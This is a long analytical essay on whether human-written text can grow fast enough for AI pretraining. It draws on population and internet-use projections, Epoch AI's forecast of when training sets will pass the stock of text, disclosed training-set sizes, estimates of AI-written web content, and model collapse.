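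The argument from link rot gives the rate at which people add pages, which differs from net growth. If the size of Google's index is constant, its net growth is zero, however many pages people add. The low end of the range, zero, may therefore suit a developer who can use only the pages that Google lists today, while the high end, 10%, may suit one who can use an archive that never deletes anything.

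Later papers often replace the range with a single number. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that each year web data grows by 3% and pretraining compute grows fourfold, citing Villalobos and colleagues for the web data. The 3% figure is reasonable because it is close to the growth in both internet users and text per page, but it is less certain than it looks without the range.

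*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also states that compute is growing faster than the supply of text, citing Villalobos and colleagues and Common Crawl. Repeating the claim in more papers does not make it much more certain, because the papers all rely largely on the same 2024 estimate and crawl statistics.

The next table gives the doubling time for each possible growth rate and shows how long the effective stock would take to grow fivefold, the increase Hage's model requires.

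| Growth of text | Doubling time | Time to grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | Never | Never |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 54 years |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 33 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 17 years |
| 15% a year (Hage's assumption) | 5 years | 12 years |

If the usable share of text stays the same, growth at Hage's rate from 2024 would supply enough text by about 2036, two years before his model was due. Growth of 10% a year would supply enough around 2041, and growth of 3% around 2078.

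## Why human authorship limits the growth of text

Page counts leave the growth of online text anywhere between 0 and 10% a year. Counting the people who write the text gives a second estimate, and a better basis for forecasts, because demographers can project the number of people more reliably than anyone can project the size of Google's index. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

new text per year = population × share of people online × text per user.

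When numbers are multiplied, their growth rates roughly add. For new text to double every five years, as Hage's assumption requires in the long run, the three rates would have to keep adding up to about 15% a year.

The online essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a general argument against this. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they reach the edge, and the essay predicts that AI will run into a similar limit on data. It also acknowledges that the general rule doesn't help unless we know when growth will stop, since the limit could be too far away to matter. For text, we can check each of the three factors to see how close the limit is.

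### How many people there will be

*World Population Prospects 2024* (UN DESA, 2024) projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slowly decline. Population growth will therefore add only about a quarter to the number of possible authors over about sixty years.

The UN has been lowering this projection. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN projected in its 2019 edition that there would be 10.9 billion people in 2100, with no peak before then. In its 2022 edition, it projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. The UN now gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

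The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak even earlier, in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the peak at 9.0 billion people, according to a Chinese news story, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend in fertility was downward in 219 and levelling off in none, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average, which probably explains part of the difference between the forecasts.

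This dispute hardly affects a forecast of text for 2040, because everyone who will be 16 or older in mid-2040 was born by mid-2024. Even at the peak, the lower projection has only 13% fewer people than the UN's. Hage's model requires five times the effective stock of text, so a 13% error in population would not close that gap or widen it much.

### How many of them are online

The share of people who use the internet has followed an S-curve, rising from almost zero in 1990 to half in 2016. According to the ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, it rose from 74% (6.1 billion people) in 2025 to 76% (6.3 billion) in 2026, so the number of users grew by about 3%.

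Two billion people are still offline, and many of them will get access. Only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. But even if all 10.3 billion people at the UN's projected peak were online, there would be only 1.6 times as many users as in 2026. On the UN's main projection, the number of internet users will not double again this century. For new users alone to sustain Hage's rate, that number would have to double by 2031 and again by 2036.

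The newcomers' writing may be more useful to developers than its share of these totals, because much of it will be in languages that have very little text online. But for a developer who mainly needs more text of any kind, it provides less than one more doubling of the supply.

### How much each of them writes

The optimistic case therefore depends on text per user. Villalobos and colleagues held this constant, although they recognised that it varies between countries and over time. Their main evidence is that the number of tweets per Twitter user has stayed roughly the same. The average user posts 1.3 times a day, with about seven tokens per post.

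The number of posts per user on one platform is weak evidence for such an important assumption. Someone who joins a second platform might keep writing as much on the first and so write more in total, but this measure would not show the increase. Someone who switches from writing posts to making videos may produce less text.

The estimate for the whole internet shows how much room there is for growth. Its range for text uploaded in 2024 is 180 to 500 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 300 trillion. This figure covers a year's output of all online text, good and bad, and equals the effective stock only by coincidence. If the number of internet users grew as fast in 2025 as in 2026, there were about 5.9 billion in 2024. On average, each wrote about 140 tokens, or 110 words, a day, which takes less than three minutes to type at 40 words a minute.

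People today write far less than their typing speed allows. Someone who typed for eight hours would produce about 19,000 words, more than 170 times the daily average. People write so little because they have other things to do and a limited amount they want to say.

Steady doubling would use up this spare time within decades. Suppose that the stock of text doubles every five years from 2024 and that the number of users grows as the UN and ITU figures suggest. By 2040, the average user would have to write about 1,000 words a day, which would take 25 minutes to type. That is physically possible, though it is a lot for an average that includes small children. Typing would take about three and a half hours a day by 2056 and 24 hours a day by around 2070. Dictation would allow only one or two more doublings, because people speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, two and a half to four times the typing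 speed assumed here.

Cameras are not limited in this way. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times the video now on the web. The authorship argument therefore applies to writing and speech but doesn't show that every kind of data must grow slowly.

People can also write more than developers can use. Villalobos and colleagues' yearly figures for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit add up to about 12 trillion tokens. Adding their 165 trillion for messages on Meta's apps gives 177 trillion, almost exactly the low end of their range for all uploads. They don't say they calculated the low end this way, but the match suggests that this lower figure is mostly private chat. If conversations keep moving from public forums to messaging apps, people could write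 more every year while the public supply shrinks.

### Adding up the years people have spent online

The model gives the text added each year. To get the stock, Villalobos and colleagues add up all the years since 1950, which they chose as a starting point because nobody was online then. They model the number of users in year *x* as

users(*x*) = population(*x*) / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (*x* − 2016))).

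The fraction is an S-curve that reaches one half in 2016, and 0.15 sets how steeply it rises. The stock in year *y* is then

stock(*y*) = *D* × (person-years of internet use from 1950 to *y*) / users(2024),

where *D* is the text uploaded in 2024. A person-year is one person using the internet for one year, so a billion users in a year add a billion person-years. Dividing by the number of users in 2024 converts the total into years of output at the 2024 rate.

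The curve gives a total of roughly 70 billion person-years by 2024, more than half of them since 2016. With 6.3 billion users in the model that year, this equals about 11 years of output at the 2024 rate. The published stock of 3,100 trillion tokens is a similar multiple, at a little over ten times the middle estimate for 2024. Both multiples are far below the three decades and more that people have been writing online because so many of them came online recently.

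On the curve, 82% of the world is online in 2026, six percentage points more than the ITU's figure. The error is small for this purpose, and it means that slightly more of the growth in users is still to come than the curve implies.

A larger weakness is that the formula assumes the average person online wrote as much in 1998 as in 2024. If early users wrote more, perhaps because more of them were academics and programmers, the formula underestimates the amount of old text. If they wrote less, because they had dial-up connections and no smartphones, the formula overestimates it. The formula also doesn't account for link rot, since it treats all text ever posted as still available.

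### A worked example for 2024 to 2040

The UN's main projection is about 8.5 billion people in 2030 and 9.6 billion in 2050, according to the Population Institute (2025), so the population in 2040 would be about 9.1 billion. If 93% of people are online then, as in high-income countries now, there will be 8.5 billion users, 44% more than in 2024.

If each user keeps writing the same amount of text, yearly output rises by the same percentage as the number of users, from 300 trillion tokens to about 430 trillion. If the rise is steady, output averages 365 trillion tokens a year, so people add about 5,800 trillion in 16 years. The stock grows from 3,100 trillion tokens to about 8,900 trillion.

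The table compares this with Hage's rate and with a scenario where the number of users stops growing. Stocks are in trillions of tokens.

| | Users stay at 5.9 billion | Users grow to 8.5 billion | Stock doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in 2024 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Stock in 2032 | 5,500 | 5,800 | 9,400 |
| Stock in 2040 | 7,900 | 8,900 | 28,500 |
| Yearly growth in 2024 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
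| Yearly growth in 2040 | 4% | 5% | 15% |

In 2024 the authorship model is not far from Hage's assumption. The difference is that its growth rate halves by 2040. Constant yearly output makes the stock grow linearly, so its percentage growth falls. If the stock starts out equal to *T* years of output, its growth rate after *t* more years is

growth rate = 1 / (*T* + *t*).

With *T* at about ten years, annual growth is 10% now, 5% after ten years and 2.5% after thirty. Adding another 2.6 billion users slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

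Most of these tokens are on closed platforms, so the totals are a poor guide to how much text a developer could use. The growth rates are more useful if the public, good-quality share stays constant. The current rate of 10% is at the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues chose for the indexed web. In the authorship model, this rate falls over time, so the fivefold increase that Hage's model requires would take until the mid-2050s instead of about 2041, or until about 2065 if the number of users stopped growing.

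### Why the early web looked exponential

The same model produces exponential growth when few people are online. On the fitted S-curve, the share online grows each year by about

15% × (1 − share online).

When almost nobody is online, the number of users grows by nearly 15% a year and doubles every four to five years. The growth rate falls to 7.5% when half the population is online, and to 1.5% at 90%. As long as yearly output grows exponentially, the total stock of text grows at about the same rate, because most of it is always recent.

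Hage's five-year doubling time would therefore have been about right in that early phase. The growth came from people going online for the first time, which each person can do only once.

The number of indexed pages doubled every 15 to 21 months between 1997 and 2005, far faster than the number of users in the model, so new users don't fully explain the early web's growth. Part of the difference comes from the fitted curve, which has 2% of the world, or about 100 million people, online in 1990. That is far too many, so the curve must understate how quickly the real number grew afterwards. Companies, newspapers and universities were probably also putting existing documents on the web, which they could do only once for each document.

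### Paying people to write

If volunteers don't write enough, developers could hire writers. Villalobos and colleagues considered ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. The calculation is

10 million × 40 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 70 trillion words a year,

or about 88 trillion tokens. They put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars in wages and concluded that this was unlikely to be an economical way of getting text for general pretraining, though it might be worth doing on a small scale for particular kinds of data.

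The calculation overstates the writers' output because it gives them no days off. With 250 working days a year, they would produce 48 trillion words, or 60 trillion tokens, a year. If all of it were good and a model could usefully train on it several times, it would add 180 to 300 trillion tokens a year to the effective stock. Hage's model needs about 1,200 trillion tokens more than the present effective stock, so the writers would close the gap in four to seven years. This would cost perhaps one or two trillion dollars in total, compared with the $1 billion Hage expected the training run itself to cost.

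Forty words a minute is also a typing speed, and people compose more slowly than they type, especially when they have to check facts or work out an argument. If each writer finished 1,000 good words a day, ten million of them would produce only about 3 trillion tokens a year, and closing the gap would take about a century. There are not enough people who know a subject well to make up the difference by hiring ten times as many. Paid writing therefore makes most sense where a small amount of expert text is valuable, such as worked solutions to hard problems.

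### Whether each person could write more

Output has grown before when publishing became easier. In 1980, people who wanted to write for strangers usually had to persuade an editor, but by 2010 they could start a blog in a few minutes. Many people who would never have published anything now write in public every day. A forecast from 1980 that held text per person constant would have been too low.

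The same change seems unlikely to happen again. Posting text already costs almost nothing, so the main remaining limit is the time it takes to write, and cheaper computers don't reduce that unless they do some of the writing. Readers' time is limited too. Text doesn't need readers to be useful for training, but most people write because they hope somebody will read it.

Research papers are more promising, because the number of researchers can grow much faster than the population. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* states that the number of papers has grown fast and is starting to flatten out, but gives no figures. Either way, papers contain too little text to change the total. The 101 million academic PDFs that the Olmo developers collected came to less than one trillion tokens. Ten times as many of the same length would still provide under 10 trillion.

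Human writing can grow exponentially, but only slowly. If the population grew by 0.9% a year, roughly its recent rate, and each person kept writing the same amount, yearly output would double every 77 years. The stock's growth rate would settle at 0.9% instead of falling towards zero, and a fivefold increase at that rate would take about 180 years. Even this is optimistic, because population growth is slowing. The Population Institute projects an increase of about 40 million people a year by 2050, or 0.4%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 170 years. The growth rate of human writing is already well below what Hage assumed and will keep falling as the last new users come online.

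## Finding the date when demand passes supply, and checking past forecasts

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than any other developer had disclosed. The indexed web held an estimated 510 trillion tokens, or 34 times as many. If both quantities grow at steady rates, the time until a single training run would use the whole stock is

years = ln(*S* / *D*) / (ln(1 + *d*) − ln(1 + *s*)),

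where *S* is the stock, *D* is the largest training set, and *d* and *s* are the yearly growth rates of training sets and of the stock. If the stock grows as fast as training sets do, the two never meet.

Suppose the stock of text grows 3% a year. If computing power doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, the square-root rule implies that training sets must grow 19% a year. They would then reach the size of the stock after about 24 years, around 2048. If training sets instead double every year, which is roughly what the actual growth of training compute requires, they would reach it in about five years, in 2029. The table gives the number of years for other combinations.

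| Growth of text | Training sets grow 19% a year | Training sets double every year | Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 3% a year | 24 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 10% a year | 45 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| 15% a year (Hage's assumption) | about 100 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

If compute follows Moore's law and the stock of text grows 3% a year, the stock will last 24 years, and text that already exists accounts for 20 of them. At 15% growth, the stock would nearly keep pace with demand and last about a century, so Hage's argument would be almost right if compute followed Moore's law and text grew as he assumed. Steady 10% growth would give about 45 years, but growth that starts at 10% and then falls, as in the authorship model, would give only about 28.

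At the rate AI training sets are actually growing, the growth of the web hardly changes the date when demand passes supply. If training sets double every year, a web that grows at Hage's rate delays that date by 15 months compared with a web that has stopped growing. If they grow 2.4-fold a year, the delay is nine months.

Rapid growth in demand also makes the date less sensitive to errors in the estimated stock. If the web held ten times as much text as estimated, demand would pass supply 16 years later on the Moore's-law schedule, but less than three years later with 2.4-fold growth. Starting from the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens instead of the raw 510 trillion shortens every wait in the table by 15%.

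### Epoch AI's forecast

Villalobos and colleagues made the same comparison using probability distributions instead of single numbers. They projected demand in two ways. The first extends the historical trend, in which training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The second takes a forecast of the compute used in the largest training run each year and converts it to tokens with the square-root rule. That forecast extends the growth in compute between 2010 and 2022, but with limits, including a cap on spending at 1% of the world's economic output.

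The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when the compute-based one starts to slow. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that compute could grow fast enough to sustain the historical trend, but they gave both projections equal weight to reflect their uncertainty. The combined probability that demand will be below any given training set size is the average of the probabilities from the two projections.

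The median date at which a training run would use the full effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. At that point the run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

These dates assume the optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use more, which is called overtraining. At five times the optimal ratio, a model needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. That is almost a year's growth in demand, so the median date shifts earlier, to 2027. At 100 times the optimal ratio, a model needs ten times as much text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers would be using the full stock in 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had about ten times the optimal ratio, and the 8-billion-parameter version had nearly 100 times. The largest models usually have lower ratios, because overtraining them takes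 so much compute.

The forecast also includes a test of whether a faster-growing web would help. If web text grew 20% a year for ten years instead of 10%, the stock would end up about 2.4 times as large (0.4 orders of magnitude). Training sets grow by that much in a year, so even a decade of faster growth would delay the date when demand passes supply by only about a year. By 2028, after just four years of faster growth, the delay would be about five months.

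Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private text, meaning social media posts and messages, would delay the date when demand passes supply by only about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of it.

AI progress could continue after demand for data passes supply. Developers could keep the training set the same size and add parameters, which could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before levelling off, according to the Chinchilla formula.

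### The 2022 forecast and its revision

The original 2022 version of the study gave much earlier dates for good text and much later ones for text in general.

| | 2022 version | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Good text available | About 10 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens, counting repetition |
| Growth of that text | 4 to 5% a year | 0 to 10% a year |
| Largest training set at the time | About 2.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
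| Growth of training sets | 69% a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Full use of good text | Probably before 2026 | 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032) |
| Full use of all text, good and bad | 2030 to 2050 | No separate forecast |

Training sets did pass 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Databricks reportedly used 12 trillion for its model DBRX in March, and Meta used 15 trillion in April. If anything, the 2022 version of the paper underestimated demand. The largest training set grew about sixfold between October 2022 and April 2024, while the paper's trend implied little more than a doubling.

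Yet developers did not run out of good text, because the estimate of the stock was far too low. The revised estimate is thirty times larger, which adds about four years' supply if demand grows 2.4-fold a year. The forecast moved back by close to the same amount from the earlier date, which Villalobos and colleagues summarise as 2024.

Between the two versions, a reader of the forum thread *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* asked about the prediction that text would run out by 2040. The reply described a "soft consensus at Epoch" that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, because developers would generate text and find ways to use less data. It added that this view rested more on intuition than on rigorous research.

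### How large training sets have become

The next table lists some of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed since GPT-3, along with a few smaller ones for comparison.

| Model | Date | Trillion tokens | Relative to GPT-3's 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 5 times |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 50 times |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40, including images | 133 times |
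| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 120 times |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 17 | 57 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | about 31, including images | about 100 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 110 times |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 | 79 times |

Most of the figures up to 2025 are in Epoch AI's table of training sets. The figure for Scout is Meta's own, quoted in Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The figure for Kimi is the sum of the roughly 15 trillion mixed text and image tokens in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and the 16 trillion tokens of the model it builds on.

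From GPT-3 to Qwen3, the largest text-only training set grew about 2.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the trend in Epoch's forecast. It grew 2.4-fold between Llama 3 and Qwen3, which came out almost exactly a year apart. After Qwen3, the disclosed figures stopped rising. If the trend had continued from Llama 3, the largest training set at the end of 2026 would have about 150 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of Qwen3's or Scout's.

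Epoch AI's own estimates of the trend also differ. Its table page lists growth of 3.7-fold a year for language models, which would imply a training set of nearly 500 trillion tokens by the end of 2026, far larger than any disclosed.

### Chollet's prediction

Chollet wrongly predicted in August 2020 that nobody would be able to train a model on a hundred times more data than OpenAI was already using. A hundred times GPT-3's training data is 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than that less than five years later, and DeepSeek also passed that amount in 2026.

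The margin is small, though, and depends on how one counts GPT-3's data. Epoch AI lists 370 billion data points for GPT-3, not 300 billion. A hundred times that is 37 trillion. Of the models above, only Scout exceeds that figure, and its total includes images.

Chollet argued that the necessary text did not exist. The best evidence against this is a collection that anyone can download. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe 30 trillion tokens of text from web crawls, in almost 200 languages, gathered without using private messages or paying writers. That is a hundred times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, though the two are not fully comparable because GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English.

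Chollet had also overestimated the previous step, guessing that GPT-3 used at least 100 times as much data as GPT-2. According to Epoch AI's figures, the increase was about 34-fold. Developers had made another increase of about that size by April 2024, when Llama 3 used 50 times as much data as GPT-3.

The same prediction would be much more likely to hold today. A hundred times Qwen3's training data is 3,600 trillion tokens, which is 12 times the effective stock and more than the estimated 3,100 trillion on the whole web, including closed platforms. Chollet was right that a few large increases in training data would reach the limit of human text, but he put that limit at least ten times too low.

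A forum commenter who also took GPT-3 as the starting point estimated that training data could grow by no more than 100 to 1,000 times. This range has held up well. Developers have disclosed increases of a little over 100 times, and the effective stock is 1,000 times GPT-3's training data. The commenter was less accurate about the sources, expecting larger public crawls to supply at most a tenfold increase and private material, such as emails and stored documents, to supply the rest. Public crawls alone have supplied about a hundredfold increase.

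### Undisclosed sizes

The companies with the most computing power often do not publish the size of their training sets, so the largest disclosed set may not be the largest that exists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that AI developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Training data and training compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about.

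Outsiders can estimate the size of a training set from the compute used, but the results vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 20 tokens per parameter and estimated about 13 trillion tokens each for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's table gives 4.9 trillion for GPT-4.

The same table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be 500 times GPT-3's data and half the effective stock. It is also more than six times the figure for a smaller model released on the same day. OpenAI has not published a token count for either model. The entry is probably an estimate from compute, so it is weak evidence that anyone has trained on this much text.

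Developers who release their models are more open about the size of their training data, but they rarely describe its content. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open model releases against 24 criteria. They found adequate information on the amount of data for 37 releases, on the mix of subjects for three, and on the mix of languages for two. Newer releases were often less informative than older ones. DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Readers can therefore usually find out how many tokens an open model was trained on, but not how many were distinct or written by people.

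Even published totals can conflict. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for each of the Llama 4 models, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, gives the same number for Llama 4 as a whole. Tramel quotes Meta's figures as 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for the larger Maverick.

### Repeated and machine-written text

Repetition can inflate published totals because developers usually report the number of tokens the model was trained on, including repeats. The Allen Institute, for example, trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens in one and a half passes, so the distinct text came to about 4 trillion tokens. Epoch's database is meant to exclude repeats. *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), in which Our World in Data republishes the database, defines the size of a training set as the number of unique data points.

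Few reports make the conversion easy, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) has a table that lists each source's original token count, number of passes, and resulting total. The counts are approximate because they come from the descriptions of the original datasets, which may have used different tokenizers.

DeepSeek seems to have relied less on repetition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, and the company trained the larger of its two models on 33 trillion, which suggests about one pass. If these tokens are nearly all distinct, they already equal a third to a half of the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text that the effective stock represents. The collection also includes code and long documents that are not web pages, so not all of it comes from that stock.

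This comparison is a better guide to how close developers are to the limit than dividing 33 trillion tokens by 300 trillion. That division suggests they have used only 11%, because the 300 trillion includes repetition. A developer who follows Epoch's trend would have to start repeating most of the web's good text once training sets pass 60 to 100 trillion tokens, a year or two before the crossing date.

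Machine-written text can also inflate the total. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model in the table above was trained on 17 trillion tokens. According to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*, AI models produced more than 8 trillion of these by rephrasing existing text. That leaves at most 9 trillion tokens written by people, or 30 times GPT-3's training data.

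### Whether 2028 still looks right

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its forecast date since June 2024. The first year of its 80% interval is almost over, and no disclosed training set exceeds about an eighth of the effective stock. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from 40 trillion tokens in mid-2026, and the stock of text grows 3% a year, demand would pass supply around the end of 2028.

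Extrapolating training compute gives a similar date. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and by mid-2026 the largest known run was that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch expects models to use the full stock of text at a hundred times that level. If compute grew four- to sixfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would get there during 2028. Counting from mid-2026 instead, because no larger run was known by then, gives 2029.

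But developers may need far more text for their compute than this calculation assumes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, by the formula for training compute. The square-root rule gives less than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. The ratio of tokens to active parameters was 34 times the optimal ratio.

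If the largest developers train in the same way, demand passes supply in 2026, about two years before Epoch's median estimate. A run with Grok 4's compute would use about 240 trillion tokens, four-fifths of the effective stock. No company has disclosed a training set that large, and a ratio that suits DeepSeek's model may not suit one trained with 50 times the compute.

The stock could also be larger than Epoch estimated. Willison (2026) quotes a technical paper in which Microsoft reports crawling and parsing about 1.2 trillion pages of the public web. That is nearly five times the central estimate for Google's index and matches the top of that estimate's range. Some of the pages are probably copies or repeat visits, as in Common Crawl. Even if they were all distinct and as useful as the average page, the larger stock would delay the crossing by less than two years.

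## Whether machine-written text restores exponential growth

The number of people and the hours in their day limit how much they can write. A language model writes whenever somebody pays to run it, so its output depends on different quantities:

new text per year = number of chips × tokens per chip per second × seconds in use.

Chip makers keep increasing the number and speed of chips, which can run around the clock. If models can learn from machine-written text as well as from human writing, the supply of training data could grow exponentially again, driven by computing power instead of population.

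### How much machines write

In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, according to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or 15% of the 300 trillion that people put online. At that rate, one company's models would take at most about two years to match the amount of distinct, good text on the indexed web.

The latest counts are much larger but harder to interpret. By May 2026, Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That rate is 128 times the rate at which people write online. But the total includes text the models read, and a chatbot may reread the whole conversation each time the user replies. The Decoder objected that an earlier Google figure, 1.3 quadrillion a month, mostly reflected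 computing effort rather than use. Still, if Google's models wrote only one in every 128 of the tokens they processed, they would match the output of everyone online.

The growth of machine-written text is easier to establish than its amount. Google's count was 980 trillion in June 2025 and more than tripled over the next eleven months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) was growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months, while human output takes about 30 years to double under the authorship model. Text may grow more slowly than capacity, because developers can use the extra computing power to run larger models, which need more operations for each token.

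Writing text also takes only about a third as many operations per token as training on it. A model with 100 billion active parameters could write the 1,500 trillion tokens that Hage's model needs with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than Grok 4's training run took, and about 1/2,300 of the compute needed to train Hage's model. In practice, writing the text would take more chip time than the FLOP count implies, because chips usually work less efficiently when they write than when they train. Even so, a developer who could afford to train the model could easily afford to generate the text.

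### How much of the web machines have written

Most machine-written text goes to one user and never appears on the web. Four recent studies estimated how much does appear there. Two of them looked at new material in English. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites through the Internet Archive, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, sampled articles from Common Crawl. The other two, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), looked at both old and new pages.

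| Study | What it sampled | Date of estimate | Share with AI text | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35%, written or assisted | Pangram v3 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles | Early 2026 | 50%, mostly AI-written | Average of three |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages per crawl | July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors |

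The last two studies disagree by more than the table shows. For pages wholly in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, over three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues, though both teams used Common Crawl and had one detector in common.

Detector errors explain a little of this. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages and correctly flags a share *s* of machine-written ones, then

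true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for their detector's errors. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by people. Using a different threshold, Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72% of fully machine-written passages in labelled English text. With these values, the correction raises the 10% to 13%.

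The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes 42% of what Common Crawl collects. If none of the excluded pages contained machine-written text, their 33% would be about 19% of all English pages. The different thresholds could plausibly explain the remaining gap between 13% and 19%.

The correction for wrongly flagged pages looks sound. A newer commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, including neither of those two, so its flags were almost certainly mistakes. The results for languages other than English are much weaker. The open detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in the non-English test set, and over half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered.

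The estimates for new material have a different weakness. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, close to the figure from Dolezal and colleagues. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study. Those pages are not a random sample, because news sites and blogs date their pages more often than local businesses such as plumbers do.

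These shares are large, but they imply little growth in the web. If machines write half of new articles, and people write as many as before, machines have doubled the number of new articles only once. Graphite found that the share reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release and then stayed near 50% for five quarters. While the share is constant, the number of machine-written articles grows only as fast as the number that people write. Graphite suggests the share stopped rising because publishers found that such articles did badly in search results. If so, readers and search engines limit the amount of published machine text long before computing power does.

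According to Visokay and colleagues, the machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. It would still rise somewhat even if the share among new pages stayed constant, because new pages replace older ones. If no machine-written page took the place of a human one, a 24% share means that machines have added just under a third to the pages that people wrote, in a little less than four years. That is 7 or 8% a year, about half of Hage's rate.

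### What this does to page counts

The number of web pages is no longer even a rough measure of human writing. If the share of pages with AI text rose from 16% to 24% over the past year, the human share fell from 84% to 76%, and the total number of pages would have had to grow by about 10% just to keep the number of purely human pages constant. That is the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues gave for the growth of web text, so the web could have grown as fast as they thought possible with no net increase in purely human pages. This somewhat overstates the loss of human writing, because Visokay and colleagues count a page that a person wrote and a model edited as AI text.

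Developers can avoid some machine-written text by collecting from well-linked and institutional sites, but they will get far fewer pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 12% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27% in the bottom group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The two lowest groups produced nearly four-fifths of the overall increase in AI text. AI text appeared on 30% of pages at .com addresses and about 6% at .edu and .gov addresses.

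### How training on machine text can go wrong

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. They called the result model collapse. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. A model trains on human text, in which some facts and turns of phrase are rare.
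2. It writes a new training set of limited size. By chance, some of the rare items don't appear in it.
3. The next model trains only on this set. It has never seen the missing items, so it doesn't write them.
4. Each later generation loses more. Nothing brings an item back once it has gone.

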